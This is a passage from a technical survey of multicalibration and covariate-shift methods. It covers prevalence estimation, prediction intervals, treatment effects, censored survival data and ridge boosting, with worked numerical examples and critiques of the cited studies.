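Multicalibration therefore isn't always the better choice. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) covers the second case, where a language model judges whether answers are correct and the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the test data. In its simulation, 50% of the answers in the test data were correct, while the share in the labelled data varied from 25% to 75%. The estimator that corrected for the judge's error rates stayed unbiased, but the other four were biased whenever the two shares differed.

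*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) treats this as a choice between stability assumptions that the analyst must make before moving from a labelled base dataset to a new one. Its simulations also show that even simple calibration can remove most of the error in estimating how common a category is when there is no shift. In two of its base datasets, 20% of the items belonged to the category, but averaging the classifier's raw scores gave estimates of 39.7% for a strong classifier and 35.4% for a weak one. After calibration on at most 2,000 labelled items, the estimates were 20.4% and 19.7%.

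Linder and colleagues tested their approach in a simulation and two applications. In the simulation, the standard methods became more biased as the shift grew, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the truth. They then used the American Community Survey to estimate the share of people with a job in different US states, and a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced the bias in both applications.

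The state test has a clear advantage over the 2022 experiments because it uses many real populations with known answers. A method can't do well on all of them just because its errors happened to cancel once. The states also differ in more than their mix of people. A 40-year-old with a given education may find work more easily in one state than in another because the local economy is stronger, and a predictor trained elsewhere won't account for this unless a covariate reflects it. This could be one reason the bias nearly vanishes in the simulation but is only reduced in the applications.

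Four countries are a smaller sample, and texts also raise a problem that surveys mostly avoid. A survey has a short list of covariates, but a text has countless features, and a team has to choose which ones to calibrate the predictor for. Linder and colleagues advise that the calibration data cover the main features on which the targets may differ. If a team labels only speeches, it can't find out that the model misses attacks in posts. A team that expects to study a new country would do well to label some texts in that country's language, or at least in several languages, before relying on the estimates.

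### Independent tests

The evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Reingold is an author of both the 2022 article and the medical study, and Haimovich and Tax, who worked on the prevalence study, also developed MCGrad. Researchers who build a method know how to get the best out of it, though that doesn't make their results wrong. No outside team appears to have repeated either of the 2022 experiments, although Kim and colleagues made the data and code available. Later studies of treatment effects and survival, including one with data from the Women's Health Initiative, test more than averages.

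Ye and Li, who are not part of this group, found in the simulations described earlier that a poor choice of auditor could do harm. When the auditor could only add constants and the records weren't split into groups, MCBoost tended to increase the overall prediction error after just a few rounds, whether the starting predictor was a linear model or a random forest. Using tree auditors or splitting the records into four demographic groups generally prevented this.

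## From averages to individual predictions, intervals, treatment effects and survival

A predictor can estimate the average correctly for many target populations and still be wrong about half of the patients. Suppose three risk factors each occur independently in half of a hospital's patients, and a patient has a complication exactly when at least two are present. A predictor follows this rule, but a coding error has reversed the third factor.

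| Which of the first two factors the patient has | Share of patients | Complication rate | Average prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 100% | 100% | All |
| Exactly one | 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
| Neither | 25% | 0% | 0% | All |

In every row, the average prediction equals the complication rate. The predictor is therefore multiaccurate with α = 0 for every weighting that depends only on the first two factors, and its estimate is exact for any target where only the mix of those two factors has changed. But it gives the wrong answer for every patient who has exactly one of those factors. Its mean squared error is 0.5, twice that of a predictor that predicts 50% for everybody.

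*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of this kind to show how little multiaccuracy guarantees about individual predictions. The paper scores a rule by its *correlation* with the outcome, which for yes-or-no rules is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Tossing a coin scores 0. The predictor above also scores 0, and relabelling its outputs can't help, because half of the patients have a complication whether it predicts one or not. Yet a rule that uses only the first factor is right for 75% of patients, a correlation of 0.5. The predictor does no better than a coin toss even though this rule belongs to the auditing class.

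In learning theory, a *weak learner* is a method that finds a rule better than coin-tossing whenever the class contains a good enough one. Multiaccuracy provides a weak learner only if the class contains a rule with correlation above 0.5. If the best rule has correlation ρ, the multiaccurate predictor has correlation at least 2ρ − 1 − 2α. For example, if some rule in the class is right for 90% of patients, then ρ is 0.8 and the predictor's correlation is at least 0.6 when α is zero. A doctor who predicted a complication with probability p(x) would be right at least 80% of the time. Assuming standard cryptography is sound, Casacuberta and colleagues can construct predictors that fail in a similar way for almost any auditing class that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

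These are worst cases. Each MCBoost correction lowers the squared error, so a team that starts from a decent random forest shouldn't end up with anything like the reversed predictor. An ordinary accuracy check on the source data would also expose it immediately. The result mainly limits what a team can promise. A certificate of multiaccuracy covers only averages, so a hospital that uses the predictor to treat individual patients needs other evidence.

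### Adding calibration

Much of the problem disappears if the predictor is also calibrated over the whole source population. In the example, the outcome rate is 50% among patients with a prediction of 0% and also among those with a prediction of 100%, so calibration changes both predictions to 50%. The predictor now fails the multiaccuracy audit, because patients with both of the first two factors have an outcome rate of 100%. Correcting for this gives predictions of 100%, 50% and 0% in the three rows of the table. The new predictor passes both tests, and someone who acts on it is right for 75% of patients, which matches the best rule that uses only those two factors.

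Casacuberta and colleagues prove that this works in general. If a predictor is multiaccurate and calibrated, both with tolerance α, then choosing the outcome with the higher predicted probability gives a correlation with the true outcome at most 4α below that of the best rule in the class. Calibration alone could fail only if the predictions were all close to 50%. Multiaccuracy prevents that, since a rule that correlates with the outcome would reveal the bias.

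The combination also takes much less computation than full multicalibration. Suppose the auditor finds a rule with a correlation of 0.1 in each search, and the tolerance is also 0.1. Ignoring constants, the theoretical limit is about 100 searches for calibrated multiaccuracy and about a million for multicalibration. Casacuberta and colleagues add that standard regression and calibration software is enough to achieve the combination in practice.

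The guarantee compares the predictor only with rules in the auditing class, so auditing with crude rules may produce a crude predictor. It also applies to the source, and calibration over a whole population can fail on a different target. The predictor that gave everybody 18% was calibrated over the whole source population but not over the older target population.

### When calibration carries over

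Weighting the source records that receive the prediction v by w(x) gives them the same mix of covariates as the target records that receive v. If the weighted average of Y − v is zero, the outcome rate among those target records is v, as calibration requires. A predictor that is multicalibrated on the source for a class containing w therefore stays calibrated on the target.

Suppose a predictor assigns 30% to everyone in a group in which half the people smoke. Smokers have an outcome rate of 50% and non-smokers 10%, and these proportions are the same at every age. A team that audits by age and prediction finds nothing wrong, and the 30% remains correct in any target where only the age mix differs. In another target, where 80% of the group smokes, the rate is 42%. The team could have found the problem on the source by auditing smokers who received the prediction 30%. Even in the first target,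 where the predictor is calibrated, 30% is a poor prediction for an individual smoker.

To keep a predictor *multicalibrated*, the source audit must include w(x) multiplied by each group's indicator, as with multiaccuracy for groups within a target, but it must also check these products among records with the same prediction. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) give the general condition in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*. They require that multiplying any function in the auditing class by any possible density ratio gives another function in the class, and they call this closure under covariate shift.

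Only some natural classes satisfy this closure condition. If C contains every function of age group, and targets differ only in their shares of those groups, the products are again functions of age group. Similarly, the product of two exponentials of linear functions, which describe the density ratios of simple logistic models, is also an exponential of a linear function. But the product of two linear functions is usually quadratic, and the product of two trees with two levels of splits may need four levels, so a team that uses ridge regression or shallow trees as its auditor can't assume closure.

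The less demanding combination of multiaccuracy and calibration can also carry over to the target if the team audits two sets of products. The products of w and c ensure multiaccuracy on the target, and the team would also have to audit each plausible w multiplied by functions of the prediction. It wouldn't need the triple products that full multicalibration requires.

### Bounding the error for individuals

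A stronger goal is for p(x) to be close to the true outcome rate p*(x) for most people in the target. *HappyMap* reaches this goal by rewriting the squared distance between them as something a source team can audit:

Eₜ[(p(X) − p*(X))²] = Eₜ[(p(X) − p*(X)) · (p(X) − Y)] = Eₛ[w(X) · (p(X) − p*(X)) · (p(X) − Y)]

The first step works because Y averages p*(x) among people with covariates x, and the second is the usual reweighting. The result is an audit of p with the weighting function w(x) · (p(x) − p*(x)), up to a change of sign. For the predictor that gives everybody 18%, in the target that is 60% old, the mean squared difference between predictions and true rates is 0.4 × 0.08² + 0.6 × 0.32² = 0.064. The square root is about 0.25, so the predictions are typically about 25 percentage points from the true rates in that target.

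The team knows neither w nor p*, so it audits the predictor with every combination of a density ratio from the propensity class Σ and a candidate q(x) from a second class, which should contain a good approximation of p*. If the predictor passes all these audits with tolerance α, its mean squared distance from p* on the target is at most α plus a term that depends on how well the two classes approximate w and p*. This bound has to be small to be useful, since a typical error of 5 percentage points corresponds to a mean squared distance of only 0.0025.

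This argument seems to assume its conclusion. A team that already had a class of models containing one close to the truth could simply fit the best model in the class. But the same audits are useful even if no candidate is close to the truth, as some algebra shows:

(p − Y)² − (q − Y)² = 2(p − q)(p − Y) − (p − q)²

If the audit with w and q passes, the target average of (p − q)(p − Y) is at most α. On that target, the squared error of p exceeds that of q by at most 2α. This holds for every candidate and every target whose density ratio is in the class, so one predictor nearly matches the best candidate for each target, even when different candidates are best for different targets. In the earlier two-drug example, the best linear model differed between populations. Multi-group learning has a similar aim for a list of groups.

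The search is the difficult part because the auditor has to look for a bad combination of a target and a rival model, while an ordinary MCBoost auditor only fits the residuals.

Wu and colleagues mainly study concept shift, but they also prove a bound for individual predictions under covariate shift. They show (Theorem 2.3) that if a predictor with m different prediction values is multicalibrated closely enough on the source, its mean squared error on every target in a given set is at most 3γ above the lowest that any predictor could achieve there, where γ is a margin the team chooses. The theorem doesn't require a class of candidate models, but it assumes that the auditing class satisfies closure and a *weak learning condition*.

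The weak learning condition applies to every part, above a minimum size, of every possible target. If the true rates predict at least γ better than a constant on that part, measured by squared error, some function in the auditing class must also beat the constant by γ there. Linear functions fail this condition in the two-drug example because the true rates lower the squared error by 0.04 and no linear function lowers it at all.

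This is a lot to assume. The condition covers parts of any shape, including ones no analyst would think to examine, and a team can't verify it without knowing the true rates. Both assumptions hold if people fall into a fixed list of cells, the outcome rate is the same for everyone in a cell, and the auditing class contains every function of the cell. But then calibrating the predictor in each cell obviously gives the right rates for every target, so the theorem adds little.

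The theorem also requires far more precision than is achievable in practice. Wu and colleagues measure the multicalibration error by squaring the weighted bias at each prediction value and averaging, and this error must be at most γ⁶/(256m²). With m = 10 and γ = 0.01, the typical weighted bias can't exceed about 6 billionths, and detecting a bias that small takes more than 10¹⁵ records. The theorem then guarantees a squared error within 0.03 of the best possible, which still allows predictions to be typically 17 percentage points from the true rates. The theorem shows that multicalibration can lead to good individual predictions on unseen targets, but a team can't use it to certify a real predictor.

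### Prediction intervals

To plan its beds, a hospital may want predictions such as "90% of patients like this one stay at least two days." *Conformal prediction* can produce such statements from almost any model's predictions. The analyst computes a score for each record in a calibration set, such as the distance between the prediction and the outcome, and finds a threshold that 90% of the scores fall below. Intervals built from this threshold then contain about 90% of outcomes for new records from the same population.

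*Coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals, can change with the population. If the intervals cover 95% of outcomes for young people and 70% for old people, coverage is 90% in a source population that is 20% old, but 80% in a target population that is 60% old.

HappyMap treats this like any other average that shifts. Let l(x) be a lower bound that the outcome should exceed with probability 1 − δ. The error Y − p(X) gives way to a term that compares the actual coverage with the promised one, and the condition becomes

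| Eₛ[c(X) · (1{l(X) ≤ Y} − (1 − δ))] | ≤ α

for every c in the class of density ratios. The indicator 1{l(X) ≤ Y} is 1 if the outcome is at or above the bound and 0 if it is below. The proof then runs much as it does for averages. On any target, the coverage is within α + β of 1 − δ, where β is the root-mean-square distance from the target's density ratio to the nearest function in the class. For a two-sided 90% interval, the team can train one bound that 95% of outcomes exceed and another that 5% exceed, with a total tolerance of 2α.

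The training algorithm is the same as for averages, except that it uses the new term and needs a continuous outcome. For example, if many patients stay exactly two days, moving the bound slightly past two changes the coverage abruptly. HappyMap's update rule subtracts each correction, so the algorithm needs the promised coverage minus the actual coverage. The theorem about target populations prints the opposite order, which would raise the bound where it is already too high if coded as printed.

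Correct coverage can be as uninformative as a correct average. A lower bound of minus infinity for a random 90% of patients, and plus infinity for the rest, has 90% coverage in every group and every target. *Multivalidity* is a stronger condition that rules this out. It requires the right coverage among records that share the same bound, just as multicalibration requires the right average among records that share the same prediction. HappyMap can enforce multivalidity, though the intervals may become much longer. Starting with good bounds also protects against uninformative ones. HappyMap proves, under some conditions on the outcome's distribution, that if the initial bounds have a mean squared distance of β from the ideal ones, the final bounds have a mean squared distance of at most a constant multiple of β.

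### Conformal methods for unknown mixtures

Conformal methods for changed populations already existed, and *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes two. One weights each calibration record by its density ratio and, like IPSW, requires knowledge of the target population or data from it. The other makes the threshold large enough for the worst shift in a given set, which protects coverage but can produce needlessly large sets of possible answers.

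Wang and colleagues propose an intermediate approach for targets that are an unknown mixture of known subpopulations, or *domains*. They train a *domain classifier* to estimate how likely a record is to come from each domain, then weight the calibration scores from each domain by these probabilities. One version does this separately for each new record, so it is ready before any target data arrive. Another averages the probabilities over a batch of target records and uses a single threshold for all of them.

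Both versions have coverage guarantees. The first requires the domain classifier, which predicts where a record comes from, to be multicalibrated across the possible targets. The second requires it only to be multiaccurate. HappyMap instead applies these fairness conditions to the interval itself.

Multiaccuracy is a strong requirement here because the possible targets include each domain by itself. In a target made up only of dog pictures, a multiaccurate classifier must give the dog domain an average probability of 100%, so it must give every picture 100%. The guarantee therefore applies only when the covariates determine the domain almost perfectly. Pictures of broad categories come close to this, but patients at two hospitals may have identical records.

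The main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, divided into 26 domains with three classes of object in each. Wang and colleagues created 100 targets that mixed these domains very unevenly, and aimed for 95% coverage. The standard method fell below 95% on some targets. The worst-case method met the goal on every target but covered far more than 95%. The two new versions stayed close to 95%, about as close as a method given the true mixture. The domain classifiers used a form of temperature scaling, a simple calibration method, so the experiment doesn't test whether multicalibration training would improve them further.

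A third version uses no domain labels. It compares each new picture with the calibration pictures, keeps the most similar 10%, and gives the closest ones the most weight. It reached the desired coverage in most of the targets, though no theorem guarantees its coverage. Wang and colleagues also used it to catch a language model's false answers on mixtures of trivia questions and school mathematics problems. The share it caught varied less between mixtures than the share caught with a standard threshold. However, similar examples were easy to find in that test because it had only two types of question, which were very different.

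### Treatment effects

Doctors often want to know how much a treatment would help a particular kind of patient. The *conditional average treatment effect*, or CATE, is the average difference between outcomes with and without the treatment among people with covariates x. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so the analyst can't compute the error in a predicted effect for an individual.

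Kern and colleagues avoid this problem with a *T-learner*, which fits one regression, μ₁, to treated patients and another, μ₀, to untreated patients, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. They run MCBoost separately on each regression, auditing the error Y − μ₁(X) among the treated and Y − μ₀(X) among the untreated.

In an observational study, treated patients may be older than untreated ones, so the two groups already differ from each other before anyone considers a new hospital. Kern and colleagues treat both differences as covariate shift. For each regression, the density ratio compares the target with the patients who trained that regression. If the audits cover the products of these ratios and the indicators for some groups, then for every group c,

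| Eₜ[c(X) · (estimated effect − true effect)] | ≤ 2α

The tolerance doubles because the two regressions can be wrong in opposite directions. With α = 0.01, the average effect in the target can be off by two percentage points, which is a lot for a treatment that lowers the death rate by three. As before, the bound allows larger errors in smaller groups.

The guarantee also requires that, among patients with the same covariates, treatment doesn't depend on how they would fare with or without it. A randomised trial ensures this. In an observational study the requirement can fail, for example if doctors give a drug to patients who look frail and nobody records frailty.

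Kern and colleagues also correct a more advanced method, the *DR-learner*, which gives each patient an artificial outcome whose average is the treatment effect. Let r(x) be the chance that a patient with covariates x receives the treatment. The artificial outcomes are

- μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + (Y − μ₁(X)) / r(X) for a treated patient
- μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) − (Y − μ₀(X)) / (1 − r(X)) for an untreated patient

Suppose half the patients receive a drug, and the regressions predict complication rates of 30% with it and 40% without it. A treated patient's artificial outcome is then 1.3 after a complication and −0.7 otherwise. If the true rates are 25% with the drug and 40% without it, the artificial outcomes average −0.2 among treated patients and −0.1 among untreated patients. The overall average is −0.15, which equals the true effect even though one regression was off by five percentage points. MCBoost can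 audit the artificial outcome minus the estimated effect as it would any other error.

Multiaccuracy also makes the simpler T-learner doubly robust, which can give it much of the same protection. Its estimated average effect is within 2α of the truth if either its initial regressions are accurate or its auditing class contains the weights 1/r(x) and 1/(1 − r(x)). If the auditing class is rich enough, the corrected T-learner also behaves approximately like a DR-learner that MCBoost has corrected with a smaller class.

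### Tests of the effect estimates

In two simulations, Kern and colleagues trained random forests on 500 to 5,000 patients with ten covariates, corrected them using 500 more patients from the same population, and tested them on populations with increasingly different covariates. They repeated each setting 25 times. They mainly compared their method with the *causal forest*, a version of the random forest that estimates treatment effects directly.

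In the first simulation, the correction consistently lowered the T-learner's squared error under moderate and strong shifts. With little training data, the corrected T-learner also beat the causal forest. In the second simulation, the corrected DR-learner did best when the shift was strong and the training set was small. The causal forest caught up as the training data grew. In the first simulation, it was the most accurate method when there was no shift.

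Some of the gain with small training sets may come from having more data. The uncorrected methods didn't use the 500 extra patients, so with a training set of 500, the corrected methods had twice as many records. The extra records can't explain much of the difference with a training set of 5,000.

For the average effect, the most relevant comparison is with methods that reweighted the training data for the target. In the first simulation, the reweighted causal forest and T-learner had the least bias under shift, and the ridge-corrected learners were the best of those that didn't use target data. In the second simulation, only the reweighted causal forest came close to the true average effect, and only with enough training data. The corrected DR-learner was competitive with it when data were scarce and the shift was strong. The correction recovers part of what target data would provide, but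 these results are weaker than those of the voting test, where IPSW and the ridge-corrected forest performed almost equally well.

Kern and colleagues also combined a large observational study with a small randomised trial. They trained the regressions on the observational data, which may be distorted by unrecorded differences between patients, and corrected them using the trial. In simulations, a model trained only on the trial did best when the trial's participants resembled the target population. When the participants differed from it, the corrected learners were usually better. Correcting with trees gave the lowest squared error under strong shifts, whereas ridge regression had done best in the simulations without a trial.

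The Women's Health Initiative is a real case of this kind, because it ran a large observational study and a clinical trial of hormone replacement therapy in parallel. Kern and colleagues estimated the therapy's effect on systolic blood pressure, with age and ethnicity as covariates. Correcting the observational estimates with trial data reduced the bias of the average effect, even with few trial participants, and improved the estimates for women of different ages and ethnicities. The corrected T-learner was also more accurate than a causal forest trained on the observational data. A causal forest trained only on a small part of the trial had little bias on average, but its individual estimates were much less accurate.

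The true individual effects are unknown, so Kern and colleagues used estimates from a separate part of the trial as the benchmark. These estimates came from a linear model, which may favour methods with linear corrections, such as ridge regression. The test patients also came from the same trial as the patients whose data were used for the corrections. The study therefore supports using a small trial to correct a biased observational model, but it doesn't test the claim that one predictor can work well on unknown targets.

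### Survival with incomplete follow-up

Many medical studies measure the time until death or illness, but some patients leave before the researchers learn it. If someone moves away after two years, the researchers know only that the person survived at least two years. Such a record is called *censored*. The NHANES test avoided this problem by using death certificates. Treating censored patients as survivors would overestimate survival, and dropping them would usually underestimate it, because people who die early have less time to leave the study.

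Ye and Li (2024), in *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability*, replace the missing outcomes with *pseudo-observations*. They start from the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard estimate of a survival curve from censored data, which multiplies the shares of patients under observation who survive each successive death. The pseudo-observation for patient i measures how much that patient contributes to the estimate:

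n × (estimate from all n patients) − (n − 1) × (estimate without patient i)

Suppose a study follows five patients to estimate the chance of surviving five years. One dies after a year, one leaves the study after two, one dies after three, and two are still alive after five. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53%.

| Patient | Estimate without this patient | Pseudo-observation |
|---|---|---|
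| Dies after 1 year | 66.7% | 0 |
| Leaves after 2 years | 50.0% | 0.67 |
| Dies after 3 years | 75.0% | −0.33 |
| Alive after 5 years (two patients) | 37.5% | 1.17 each |

The five values average 53%, and the patient who left now has a value that a regression can use. Without censoring, every pseudo-observation would be 0 or 1. MCBoost can therefore audit the pseudo-observation minus p(X), whatever model produced p. The same method works for the *restricted mean survival time*, the average time people survive up to some limit, such as ten years.

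The mathematics is harder than for ordinary outcomes because the values can lie outside 0 to 1 and each one depends on every patient in the study, so the usual arguments for independent records don't apply directly. Ye and Li account for this dependence when they analyze how much data the method needs and when it converges. They conclude that the corrected predictor can match or improve on IPSW for the whole target population and for groups within it.

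For this to work, survival times must depend on the covariates in the same way in both populations, and patients must not leave the study for reasons related to their survival. If the sickest patients tend to drop out, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is too high. This error carries over to the pseudo-observations, so no audit that relies on them can reveal it. Ye and Li also allow a weaker condition, in which the chance of leaving depends on a few broad categories of patient. For example, men may drop out more often than women, provided that dropping out is unrelated to survival within each sex.

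Ye and Li tested the method in simulations and in a case study of cardiovascular disease risk using two large prospective cohorts. They report that the results support the method for censored outcomes in populations that differ from the source. But two cohorts provide very few real shifts, so the case study can't show how often the method would succeed at a new hospital. Differences in follow-up can also cause errors. If one cohort detects mild heart disease earlier than the other, the same patient has a shorter time to diagnosis there, and a predictor trained on one cohort will be wrong for the other even if every covariate matches.

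## Comparison with domain adaptation, which sees the target first

*Domain adaptation* methods use data from a particular target to fit or adjust a model. IPSW is one of the simplest, and the definition of universal adaptability compares predictors against it. But analysts who know their target can do better than IPSW, so a predictor that matches IPSW could still be much less accurate than the best estimate available to a hospital.

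### The most precise estimate for one known target

The better methods combine weighting with imputation. The analyst trains a predictor p, approximates the density ratio with some function a(x), and computes

Eₜ[p(X)] + Eₛ[a(X) · (Y − p(X))]

The first term is the imputed mean. The second uses the predictor's errors on the source to estimate how far off that mean is. The sum is doubly robust. If p and a are both accurate, its variance also reaches the *semiparametric efficiency bound*, the lowest variance any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples without assuming a particular form for the outcome model.

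In the age example, the outcome rate is 10% for the young and 50% for the old. Old people make up 20% of the source and 60% of the target. With 1,000 labelled source records and the exact density ratio, IPSW estimates the target mean of 34% with a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the analyst also has accurate predictions, the combined estimator reduces the standard error to about 2.2 points, because its weights multiply only the part of each outcome that age doesn't explain.

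*Targeted maximum likelihood estimation* (TMLE) reaches the same precision by correcting the predictor itself. It adds a multiple of the density ratio w(x) to p(x), choosing the multiple that makes the weighted source errors average zero. If the predictor gives everyone 18%, a simple version of TMLE adds 0.08 × w(x), which raises the predictions to 22% for the young and 42% for the old. Both predictions are wrong, but their average over the target is exactly 34%. In a hospital with the same age mix as the source, they average 26%, while the true mean is 18%.

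Fifty hospitals would therefore each need a separate correction. A single predictor with little bias at all of them would seemingly have to vary more at each hospital than a predictor corrected for that hospital alone.

### One ridge regression for every target

*Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient* (Bruns-Smith, Xie and Feller, 2025) shows that, in large samples, one predictor can serve many targets without losing precision, for a broad class of shifts. The method starts with any predictor p₀, fits one ridge regression to its residuals on the source, and adds the result to p₀. This is essentially a single round of MCBoost with a ridge auditor.

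The proof rests on a known fact about ridge regression. Let φ(x) be the list of features in the regression, such as an indicator for each age group, and let rᵢ be the residual of source record i. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients b that minimise

Σ (rᵢ − φ(xᵢ)ᵀb)² + τ|b|²

where τ is a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The solution is

b = M⁻¹ Σ φ(xᵢ)rᵢ, with M = Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ + τI

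where I is the identity matrix. To find how much the regression changes a target's estimate, take the average of φ(x) over the target, φₜ, and multiply it by b:

φₜᵀb = φₜᵀM⁻¹ Σ φ(xᵢ)rᵢ = (1/n) Σ a(xᵢ)rᵢ, with a(x) = n · φₜᵀM⁻¹φ(x)

The right side is a weighted average of the source residuals, so averaging the corrected predictor over the target gives exactly the doubly robust formula with weights a(x), without the need to compute those weights.

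These weights approximate the density ratio w. With 800 young and 200 old people in the source and no penalty, the weights for the target that is 60% old are 1,000 × 0.4/800 = 0.5 for the young and 1,000 × 0.6/200 = 3 for the old. For a hospital with 90% young patients, the same regression gives 1.125 and 0.5. In general, apart from the penalty, a(x) minimises Eₛ[a²] − 2Eₜ[a] over all linear combinations of the features. Since Eₜ[a] = Eₛ[w · a], this equals Eₛ[(a − w)²] minus a constant, so the minimiser is the combination closest to w. The matrix M depends only on the source, and the target enters only through φₜ, so one regression contains a set of weights for every target.

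The penalty pulls the weights toward zero. In the example, τ = 50 lowers them to 0.47 and 2.4. If p₀ predicts 18% for everybody, the estimate for the target that is 60% old is then 30.3% instead of 34%. If p₀ predicts 12% and 46%, the estimate is 33.6%. As in the earlier theorem, the remaining bias is the error in the weights multiplied by the error in p₀.

### What the efficiency result requires

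The density ratio has to be exactly, or very nearly, a linear combination of the features. The team must fix the list of features in advance, though the list can be infinite, in which case the combinations form a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. Bruns-Smith and colleagues give the example of a large language model, where the space can contain every linear function of the model's last layer, but not everything that fine-tuning could produce. In the earlier two-drug example, a ridge regression on the two drugs alone would not qualify, but one that also included their product would.

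The starting predictor must approach the true rates as the data grow, and the product of its typical error and the typical error in the weights must shrink faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 source records, typical errors of 0.05 in both would limit the bias to 0.25 percentage points, compared with a standard error of about 0.7 points in the age example. The formal theorem states a much stronger condition, that the predictor's own typical error shrinks faster than 1/√n. Even a correct model with only a few coefficients can't meet that condition, but the proof needs only the one on the product.

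Bruns-Smith and colleagues also sketch a version for random forests, which also predict with weighted averages of training outcomes. Earlier work showed that these weights approach the density ratio in large samples. Because a forest forms its own groupings, it could cover shifts that no fixed list of features describes. In the voting test, however, correcting a forest with trees left considerable errors under logistic shifts, so a team shouldn't rely on the large-sample result without testing it.

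### Confidence intervals and retirement income

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Bruns-Smith and colleagues tested this coverage for an average derivative, which measures how much the expected outcome changes per unit of one covariate, averaged over a target. Their theory covers any quantity that depends linearly and continuously on the true outcome rates. Each such quantity has a weighting function, its *Riesz representer*, that replaces the density ratio.

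The simulations used between 50 and 500 training records with three correlated covariates, and considered three targets. One target had the same covariate distribution as the source. In the other two, the means of two covariates were one standard deviation higher or lower. Over 1,000 repetitions, intervals from ordinary kernel ridge regression contained the true value too rarely for all three targets. After one ridge boosting step, coverage was good with about 300 or more training records.

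The ordinary regression failed even where there was no shift, so the penalty must have caused part of the problem. In the age example, a ridge regression with τ = 50 leaves 20% of the error for the 200 old people, and fitting the residuals again leaves 20% of that, or 4%. The simulation didn't include a separately fitted estimator for each target, so it supports the claim about valid intervals more directly than the claim about the lowest possible variance.

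The variance formula printed with the theorem would make the intervals too narrow. It measures how much the predictions vary between records but omits the uncertainty from the source outcomes, so a predictor that gave everybody 18% would get an interval of zero width. In the age example, with 1,000 source and 1,000 target records and accurate predictions, the target records contribute a standard error of 0.6 points and the source outcomes contribute 2.2 points.

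A hospital can't work out the source's contribution from its own files. But the source team could publish the covariance matrix of the ridge coefficients along with the predictor. Each hospital could then combine the matrix with its own average features, without needing the raw source records.

Bruns-Smith and colleagues also used ridge boosting to estimate average income at each age from 65 to 89, using data from the 2018 American Community Survey. For each age, the target is a hypothetical population in which everybody is that old but keeps the same education, race, marital status and other covariates. The usual approach would need 25 separate corrections, one for each age. With an ordinary kernel ridge regression, estimated income fell by about 11,000 dollars between 65 and 89. The boosted estimates were much flatter, which agrees better with an economic model of pension and social security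 income. The ordinary regression's intervals narrowed at the oldest ages, while the boosted ones widened slightly, as expected where there are fewer people to learn from.

Nobody knows the true age profile, so the study shows that the method is convenient and gives plausible results, but not how accurate they are. Bruns-Smith and colleagues call it a highly simplified example. A single year's survey also mixes the effect of ageing with differences between generations, and reweighting the same survey can't separate the two.

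### Correcting a whole distribution

Cho, Mukhin and colleagues (2023) pursue a similar aim in *Kernel Debiased Plug-in Estimation*, but they correct an estimate of the data's whole distribution instead of a predictor. Their method multiplies the estimated density by 1 + h, where h comes from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and chooses the h that best fits the data, subject to a penalty. It repeats this step until the estimate stops changing. Every function in the space that averages zero under the final estimate then also averages zero in the data.

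An analyst can compute many quantities from this one distribution. With TMLE, the analyst needs each quantity's *influence function*, a formula for how small changes in the distribution affect it. Deriving one often takes specialist knowledge. The kernel method avoids this derivation, but it adds the condition that functions in the space can approximate the influence functions well enough.

Cho and colleagues compared the methods on simulated studies with 300 records. The table gives some of the root-mean-square errors.

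| Method | One-stage study, treatment effect | One-stage study, odds ratio | Two-stage study, treatment effect | Two-stage study, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.080 | 0.680 | 0.051 | 0.156 |
| TMLE, one correction per quantity | 0.057 | 0.406 | 0.073 | 0.265 |
| Kernel method, one correction for all | 0.059 | 0.430 | 0.030 | 0.083 |

In the one-stage study, using a single correction raised the error by only 3% for the treatment effect and 6% for the odds ratio. The kernel method's large advantage in the two-stage study is harder to interpret because, in the design as printed, earlier variables completely determine who receives the second treatment. Some kinds of patient always get it and others never do, so overlap fails and every method has to extrapolate. Both studies also involved several questions about one population, whereas a source team has one question about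 several populations.

### Predictions for individual patients

Knowing the target can matter little for individual predictions if the model can represent the true outcome rates. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study targets whose density ratio is at most B. They prove that unweighted kernel ridge regression comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case squared error on such targets. The analyst needs to know B to set the penalty, but nothing else about the target.

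The right penalty becomes smaller as B grows. A penalty that works well on the source smooths too much in regions that are rare there, and those regions may be common in the target. For a model with a fixed number of features, the bound on the squared error grows in proportion to B. In the age example B is 3, so the guarantee is about as strong as it would be with no shift and a third of the records.

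When data are limited, ridge boosting's breadth also puts it at a disadvantage in choosing the penalty. A team that serves both nearby and distant hospitals has to compromise on one penalty, while an analyst with a single target can tune the penalty for it. Bruns-Smith and colleagues say that this choice needs more work before their method is fully practical.

Target data become more valuable when the density ratio has no upper limit. For shifts whose density ratio has a finite mean square, Ma and colleagues get a near-optimal guarantee by weighting each source record by its density ratio and capping the largest weights. Their method requires knowing or estimating the ratio.

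*Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift* (Hou and Zheng, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. If the linear model is correct, weighting by the density ratio doesn't improve on ordinary least squares. But knowing the distribution of *outcomes* in the target can help, and a disease registry or census may supply it. One of the paper's estimators forces the fitted model to reproduce the target's known mean and variance.

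The gain depends on the number of coefficients. Suppose the covariates are uncorrelated, have the same means and variances in both populations, and explain half of the variance in outcomes. Hou and Zheng's formula then implies that the extra information halves the squared error of the slope with one covariate, but reduces the total squared error of the slopes by only 5% with ten. If the covariates explain less than a third of the variance, the extra information makes the slopes less accurate.

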